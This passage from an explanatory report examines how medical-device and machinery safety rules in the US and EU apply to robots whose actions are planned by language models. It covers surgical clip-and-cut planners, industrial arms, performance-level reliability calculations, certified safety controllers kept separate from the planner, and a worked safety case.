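The argument is much stronger for software whose mistakes a doctor can correct than for a robot that cuts. Monitoring detects a divided bile duct only after the patient is injured. It can also be slow to reveal a rise in errors. If an update raised the rate of wrong cuts from one in 1,000 operations to five in 1,000, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no wrong cut in the next 200 operations.

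If refused commands or takeovers by the surgeon suddenly increased, the manufacturer could treat that as an early warning and suspend the planner before anyone is hurt. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is also asking how to divide this monitoring among manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and others. The manufacturer has the model's logs, but the hospital knows whether a patient returned a week later with a bile leak.

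### When a supplier changes the model

A robot manufacturer may use a language model from another company, and that company may update the model without involving the manufacturer. The robot would then behave differently even though nobody had changed its arms, software or instructions. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes.

Controls on a change to a device can range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. A predetermined change control plan falls between the two. The manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan with the original submission. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. UpDoc has such a plan.

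A plan for the clip-and-cut planner might allow the manufacturer to retrain the duct detector on more images, as long as its error rate stayed below a fixed limit. Replacing the whole language model would be harder to include, because the manufacturer could not specify in advance how the new one would differ. SAGES, an American society of surgeons, made the related point in a 2025 white paper that existing device classes were meant for devices with fixed functions.

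Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as ways to deal with suppliers' updates. The simplest technical control is to keep using one fixed version of the model, ideally on a computer in the hospital. A contract could require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing that version or changing how it runs. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes.

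Developers should compare the old and new versions case by case, because the total score can improve even when the new version is less safe. Suppose the old model is right in 2,940 of 3,000 recorded scenes. The new model corrects 25 of the old one's errors but makes ten new ones, so the score rises to 2,955. If the ten new errors are all proposals to act on the wrong duct, and the 25 corrected errors were all needless questions, the update has made the robot more dangerous.

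The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a model's developer would confidentially describe to the agency the model's design, its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Robot manufacturers could refer to the file in their submissions. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. The FDA recognizes that model developers may have little reason to disclose so much.

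### Standards for risk, software and surgical robots

International standards describe much of the engineering work behind a submission. They are usually voluntary, but regulators recognize many of them, and manufacturers use them to show that they comply with the law.

ISO 14971 sets out how to manage a medical device's risks. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm is, reduces the risks and checks that its measures work. It must also look for new risks that those measures create and keep collecting information after the device is sold. Under the standard, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the law.

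ISO 14971 also gives an order of preference for reducing risk. For the clip-and-cut task, it would look like this:

| Order | Kind of measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe design | The robot cannot hold scissors until a nurse has inspected the clips and fitted them |
| 2 | Protection in the device | A gate blocks the cut if a clip is missing |
| 3 | Information and training | The manual tells the surgeon to confirm the duct |

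If it is practical to include a gate that checks the model's decisions before the robot acts, a manufacturer could not justify leaving it out by adding a warning to the manual. The gate also needs its own risk analysis, because blocking an action at the wrong moment can cause harm.

IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical software. The 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, has three safety classes, which are separate from the FDA's. Software is in Class A if its failure cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, Class B if it could contribute to a non-serious injury, and Class C if it could contribute to serious injury or death. Software that can cut a bile duct would normally be in Class C, which requires the most detailed design and testing. An independent hardware lock could justify a lower class only if the remaining harm could not be serious.

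A general-purpose language model would probably count as "software of unknown provenance", the standard's term for existing software that was not developed for the medical device or that lacks adequate development records. The manufacturer must specify what it needs from this software and review the supplier's published list of faults. This works reasonably well for a database with numbered bugs, but no list can cover all of a language model's failures, because they depend on the exact image and wording. This is a good reason to put the gate in a separate program, which engineers can develop fully under the standard.

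IEC 80601-2-77 applies to robotically assisted surgical equipment and adds to the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. It covers basic safety and essential performance, as well as how the robot works with detachable instruments and other equipment in the room. Essential performance means a clinical function whose loss, or decline beyond a stated limit, would create an unacceptable risk. Examples could include keeping a clamp closed on an artery and placing an instrument accurately. Passing tests of the robot's motion would not prevent it from receiving a command to cut the wrong duct.

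IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report that deals directly with autonomy, but it offers guidance, not requirements. It is the source of the division into generating, selecting, executing and monitoring. In the clip-and-cut task, the planner generates the options, the surgeon selects one by approving it, the robot executes it, and both the surgeon and a run-time monitor watch. Recording who or what does each of these at every step would help developers find decisions that the surgeon is nominally responsible for but lacks the time or information to make.

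### European rules and their dates

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is binding and already applies to surgical robots. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organization called a notified body generally has to assess the manufacturer's evidence before the device can be sold. A planner's class would depend on its function. Rule 22 puts a therapeutic device in the highest class, Class III, if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device treats the patient. A notified body might apply this rule to a robot that identifies a duct and then cuts it. Class III devices usually need a clinical investigation.

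The regulation also requires software to be repeatable, reliable and suited to its intended use, and manufacturers must reduce the risks from a single fault. Repeatability is difficult for a language model, which can produce different plans from the same input. Developers can turn off random sampling, but a slight change in the camera image may still change the plan. A deterministic gate keeps the limits on the robot repeatable when the model's plans vary.

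The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it in a safe state. A stop button that made a surgical robot open a clamp on an artery would not meet the last requirement.

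Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. For the planner, relevant evidence would include tests with smoke, frozen images and lost connections, showing that the robot reaches a suitable safe state each time.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the manufacturer planned in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as substantial. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plans. The manufacturer must also have a written agreement with the supplier of an AI component covering the information and technical access the manufacturer needs, with an exception for some open-source components.

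These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to AI in products such as medical devices on August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products and to December 2, 2027, for other high-risk AI, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

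In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act's product list where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. Manufacturers would still have to meet the Medical Device Regulation, but the Act's duties on automation bias and safe stopping might then apply to them only through later medical-device rules.

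## What industrial safety rules ask for

A company can usually sell a factory robot without any regulator examining it first. The manufacturer assesses the robot's risks, and the firm that installs it, called the integrator, assesses the finished workplace. Laws set the general duties, and technical standards, which are mostly voluntary, describe how to meet them. Committees wrote the main standards without language models in mind, so designers have to work out where a planner fits.

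### Risk assessment under ISO 12100

ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risks, gives the designer five steps to follow. The table shows how they apply to the arm that carries metal housings from a rack to a bench.

| Step | For the arm | What a language-model planner changes |
|---|---|---|
| Set the machine's limits | Housings of up to 5 kg, one rack, one bench | People can ask for anything within reach |
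| Identify the hazards | The arm hits or traps someone; a housing falls | Harmless skills can add up to a harmful plan |
| Estimate each risk | How severe the injury could be, and how likely | Nobody has records of how often the planner errs |
| Evaluate the risks | Decide which ones need reducing | Little |
| Reduce them | Slow the arm, add a scanner, train the staff | Some measures may depend on the planner |

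The first step, setting the machine's limits, causes the most trouble. The limits have to include misuse that the designer can reasonably foresee, which for an ordinary arm might mean someone climbing over the fence. If the arm takes spoken instructions, a worker may well ask it to hold a part steady while he drills it. A planner that can only choose from a fixed set of skills is much easier to assess than one that writes its own programs.

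ISO 12100 ranks ways of reducing risk in the same order as the medical-device standard, with safe design first and warnings last. For software, it refers the designer to another standard, IEC 61508, according to *AI at work* (2021).

### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 for integrators, as RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) explains. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine and excludes medical robots, according to ISO's *Robotics* (2025). An arm's hazards depend partly on its gripper, load and task, so the integrator has to assess the hazards these add. But a planner can give the arm a new task long after the integrator has left, and people may not notice that the old assessment doesn't cover the new task.

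A safety function is a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when someone comes close. The 2025 edition states how reliable these functions must be. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions and reports that the 2025 edition requires performance level d for Class II robots and level b for Class I robots, which are light and slow and exert little force.

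The new edition also describes ways of working beside people as safety functions. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. With power and force limiting, it may touch people, but not hard enough to injure them. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety* lists new cybersecurity requirements. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* notes that the revision incorporated earlier guidance on grippers and on loading by hand.

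### One dangerous failure in a million hours

ISO 13849 assigns safety functions performance levels from a to e, based on how often they fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, as when a relay sticks closed. Such a failure may do no harm if nobody is near the robot arm at the time.

Designers choose the level based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. If the arm could injure someone seriously and people are often nearby, designers choose level d when those people can usually step back and level e when they cannot.

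Suppose a function fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5%, as for the eight gallbladders, gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show a rate below the upper limit | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
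| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in 1 million | 1 million | 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 years |

One failure during the test for level d would raise the required test time to about 4.7 million hours, or 540 years. Figure's humanoids ran for about 1,250 hours at BMW. Even with no dangerous failures in that time, the upper bound on their dangerous failure rate would be about 2,400 times the limit for level d. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 2 covers the same range of failure rates as level d.

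Designers calculate a stop circuit's failure rate rather than testing the circuit for 342 years. The calculation uses the reliability of the circuit's parts, how the circuit combines them, how many faults its self-tests detect, and how well it resists faults that disable several parts at once. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists these inputs.

For example, suppose a stop circuit fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, which puts it at level a. The designer adds a second circuit, so that either one can stop the arm, and a daily test that finds any failed circuit. Both circuits then fail independently on the same day at a rate of about 2.4 in a billion per hour. If 2% of failures have a shared cause, such as overheating, these add 2 in 10 million per hour, and the pair reaches level d. If half of the failures had a shared cause, the rate would be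 5 in a million per hour, and the pair would reach only level b.

### Why the planner stays outside the safety function

Running two copies of the same planner would achieve much less, because they would make mostly the same mistakes when given the same image. Level d would allow a planner that makes one decision a minute fewer than one dangerous mistake in 60 million decisions. The best result among the gates tested earlier was no misses in 100 unsafe commands, which supports only a miss rate below 3%.

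A large manufacturer could, in principle, collect the three million hours by running 342 robots for a year. But the result would apply only to workplaces like those in the test, and only until the manufacturer replaced the model.

Measuring a planner's mistakes per hour is also a problem, because the same planner could have no dangerous failures in one factory and several a day in another. A relay wears out more or less at random, but a planner that mistakes a sheet of glass for a tray may do so every time the glass appears. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, calls this kind of failure systematic, meaning that it has a definite cause and only a change to the design or process will remove it.

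Engineers deal with systematic failures in ordinary software by controlling how they develop it. They write a specification and trace each requirement to a piece of code and a test. A language model learns its behaviour from data, so no line of code makes it keep away from people. Li and colleagues describe the conflict between flexible models and deterministic certification as a core barrier to using vision-language-action (VLA) models in industry.

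Designers therefore usually give the safety function to separate, certified hardware. A laser scanner detects the worker, a safety controller determines whether the arm may keep moving, and the drives cut or limit the power to the motors. The planner sends its requests through a different computer and cannot change the controller's limits, so the arm will still stop when someone comes near, even if the planner is wrong.

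This protection reduces output somewhat. The scanner will stop the arm for a colleague who is only walking past, and *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) reports that overly cautious stops can make robots less efficient. Staff may then try to bypass the scanner.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses a language model in the safety function. The model translates written safety regulations into conditions that software can check, and two parallel sets of hardware then check them. The prototype is meant to reach level d with an architecture in which no single fault disables the protection. Huang and colleagues present it as a path towards the standard, not as a certified system. The second set of hardware protects against a broken board, but if the language model mistranslates a rule, both sets will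 enforce the wrong condition.

### When the object is the hazard

The scanner and safety controller can measure distance, speed and force, but these measurements miss some hazards. Suppose the planner has the arm pick up a freshly cut metal sheet instead of a housing. The arm moves at its permitted speed and presses the sheet against the worker with a force of 100 newtons. The pressure would be 20 newtons per square centimetre if a rounded housing spread that force over 5 cm², but it is 2,000 when the sheet's sharp edge makes contact over only 0.05 cm². The force sensor gives the same reading in both cases.

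An open container of acid is dangerous even if the arm never touches anyone. Handing someone the wrong tool is also dangerous, even if the arm performs the handover correctly, and so is setting a gas bottle down beside a heater.

The object a robot carries can also make existing protections inadequate. Suppose the scanner and controller take 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop. A worker moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 metres in that time, so the scanner must detect her at least that far away, plus an allowance for her reach. If the planner chooses a heavier part and the arm needs 0.5 seconds to stop, she covers 0.96 metres, and a boundary set for the lighter part is too close.

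A load sensor with its own link to the safety controller could detect the heavy part, but not the sharp or corrosive one. Recognizing those requires a camera and a trained model, which brings AI back into the safety function.

### TR 5469 and TS 22440

Standards bodies have only begun to deal with this. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not currently cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information and sets no requirements. It covers three uses of AI:

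| Use | Example for the arm |
|---|---|
| AI inside a safety function | A trained camera system stops the arm when it detects a hand |
| An ordinary safety function around a machine that AI controls | A scanner and safety controller limit what the planner can do |
| AI as a tool for developing a safety function | A language model writes code for the safety controller |

The usual design pairs a language-model planner with a scanner and safety controller. TR 5469 discusses this pair as a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits. TR 5469 also suggests rating the risk of other designs by how they use AI and which class the technology belongs to. If developers cannot show directly that an AI system meets existing standards, they would set acceptance criteria for separate stages of building and running it.

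KAN, a German workplace safety body, objects to parts of this scheme in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article published before TR 5469 was final. The rating does not account for how dangerous the machine is, so a camera system that stops a small gripper could get the same rating as one that stops a press. The technology class depends only on whether the AI can comply with functional safety standards, although the report was written because suitable standards were lacking. KAN suggests that the report's list of AI's own properties, such as complexity, would be a better basis for the class. This criticism is fair, because a class that depends on existing standards gives little information about which models are safe.

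TR 5469 also warns that if a model keeps learning in use, its behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested. Further training on common cases can make it miss rare, dangerous ones. A camera system that retrains itself on thousands of images of people standing might get worse at detecting someone who has fallen.

TS 22440 is meant to turn this material into requirements, though following a technical specification is voluntary. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will cover the same three uses of AI and work alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the reason for the project is that existing standards do not fully address AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. The series is still in development. Part 3, which contains examples, is a committee draft whose comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

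The next edition of IEC 61508 may not help much, because the changes IEC lists for its hardware and system part concern topics such as self-tests and shared causes of failure, not AI. Voting on that part closed on November 13, 2026.

Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, he would expect people to ask why he took the risk. One day he might instead have to explain why he left AI out when it could have prevented an accident. A cautious way to start would be to let an AI camera system order extra stops, some of which might be needless, but not override the certified scanner's own power to stop the arm.

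### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves. An outside body must assess six categories, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One category is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", and another is machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the outside body examines only the learned safety system.

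A trained camera system that stops the arm could fall into these categories, but a planner that only chooses which housing to move would not, because it does not ensure a safety function. This gives manufacturers another reason to keep the planner separate from the system that stops the arm.

The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, argues that the term covers most machine learning, including models that stop learning before sale, because their behaviour evolved during training. A narrower reading covers only models that change in use. The regulation gives this reading some support, since it requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life. Until a court or an official guide settles the question, a manufacturer whose camera model no longer learns would be safer arranging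 the outside assessment.

Several general requirements matter for a planner even if it is outside the safety function:

- Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Such a machine must, where relevant, communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way operators can understand.
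- Designers should avoid monitoring tasks that require long concentration.
- Emergency stops are a backup to other protections and cannot replace them.

The last two requirements rule out a design that relies on someone watching the arm all day, ready to press the emergency stop. Language models are well suited to the requirement to communicate plans, but a clear explanation may not match what the arm does next.

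The rules on starting protect the technician inside the fence. After a stop, someone must restart the machine deliberately, using a control provided for restarting. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this creates no hazard. The operator must also be able to confirm that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the start. A planner cannot confirm this from a spoken instruction, so the arm should be able to move only after the gate is locked and someone has pressed a reset button outside the fence.

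If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, the manufacturer must also enable its software-based safety system to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. This would fill only part of the gap in accident records, because the duty covers the safety system, not the planner, and the data is only for showing an authority that the machine complies.

Replacing the planner's language model may not trigger a new assessment. An unplanned change counts as a "substantial modification" only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk in a way that calls for certain new protections, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system. If the old scanner still stops the arm in time, the owner could argue that replacing the model is not a substantial modification, even if the new model is more likely to pick up the sharp sheet.

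Manufacturers who follow EU-listed harmonised standards can presume they meet the legal requirements those standards cover. Until such standards appear, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to limit their liability by assessing risks against current technical standards and also considering the state of science and technology.

### Machinery and the AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, moved the Machinery Regulation to the part of the AI Act's product list where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation itself that reflect the Act's rules on matters such as human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must give a consistent level of protection and apply by August 2, 2028, when the Act's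 own duties begin for AI in other regulated products. The final amendment did not include the proposal to move medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk rules.

The amendment also changes what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. AI counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its other purposes, but not if it is used only for automation or convenience and has no bearing on safety. A manufacturer could argue that its planner falls outside this definition because the scanner and controller prevent injury when the planner fails. That argument holds for a collision but not for the metal sheet or the acid, where the danger comes from the planner's choice of object.

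Even then, the high-risk rules might not apply to the planner. The Act's test for AI in products also depends on whether the product needs an outside assessment, and an ordinary robot arm with a conventional safety system does not need one. The strictest rules would then apply to a learned camera system that protects people but not to the learned planner that puts them at risk. That is defensible if the conventional protections cover every serious hazard, which is hard to show for a robot that can pick up any kind of object.

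*AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomes the move because manufacturers will no longer face two assessments, which it says could have cost a typical smaller firm up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the decision concerning because AI now performs a growing number of safety-critical functions and investigators must be able to trace its failures. They may both be right, since one assessment costs less than two, and whether workers lose any protection depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to adopt.

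### The position in the United States

American law puts the main duty on the employer. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, enforces a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. It also enforces rules on guarding machines and locking off their power during maintenance. For robots, OSHA has long relied on these requirements instead of a dedicated standard.

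The technical detail comes from ANSI R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218. In February 2025, RoboticsTomorrow reported that work to adopt the new edition was under way, with publication expected later that year. The standard is voluntary, but OSHA can cite such standards as evidence that an industry recognizes a hazard. OSHA does not require outside assessment of learned safety components, as the EU does, so officials may not examine one until after an accident.

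### A safety case for the arm and the worker

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and links each to evidence. It is useful for a language-directed robot because no single standard covers the whole system, and because a reader can see which claims depend on certified parts and which depend on the planner.

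The main claim here is that the arm will not seriously injure a worker who leans into its path while it carries housings from the rack to the bench. The claim applies to one arm, one layout and smooth-edged housings of up to 5 kg.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The scanner detects her in time | Certificate for level d; tests at each point of entry | She leans over the bench, above the scanner's beam |
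| 2. The arm stops before she reaches it | Stopping times measured with a 5 kg load | The brakes wear, or the load is heavier |
| 3. The planner cannot override the stop | Separate controller; attempts to defeat it | A technician later connects the two for convenience |
| 4. The gripper keeps its hold during a stop | Repeated power cuts with a housing in the gripper | Oil on the housing makes it slip |
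| 5. The arm carries only smooth housings of up to 5 kg | Tests of the planner and its camera | A similar part with a sharp edge appears on the rack |

Engineers can support the first four claims with measurements and calculations, and regular inspections can keep them true. The fifth claim is the weakest because it depends on the planner. Two of the other claims rely on the fifth, since a heavier part can lengthen the stop in claim 2 and slip from the gripper in claim 4.

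Suppose the planner chooses the right part in all of 3,000 tests. The upper bound on its error rate is then 0.1%. At one pick a minute, that allows a wrong part about every 17 hours, a rate 60,000 times the limit for level d. Most wrong parts would hurt nobody, because the worker is usually elsewhere and many of the parts would be harmless. But the safety case would need evidence about how often she is there and what else is on the rack, and both can change from week to week.

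A better solution is to make claim 5 independent of the planner. The integrator could replace the open rack with a feeder that only a housing fits through, and have staff remove sharp edges from the housings before loading them. The planner could then choose the wrong housing but not a metal sheet. This is the kind of measure that ISO 12100 puts first, but it gives up some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive. If the arm is meant to fetch whatever people ask for, someone has to find evidence that claim 5 holds for every object within its reach.
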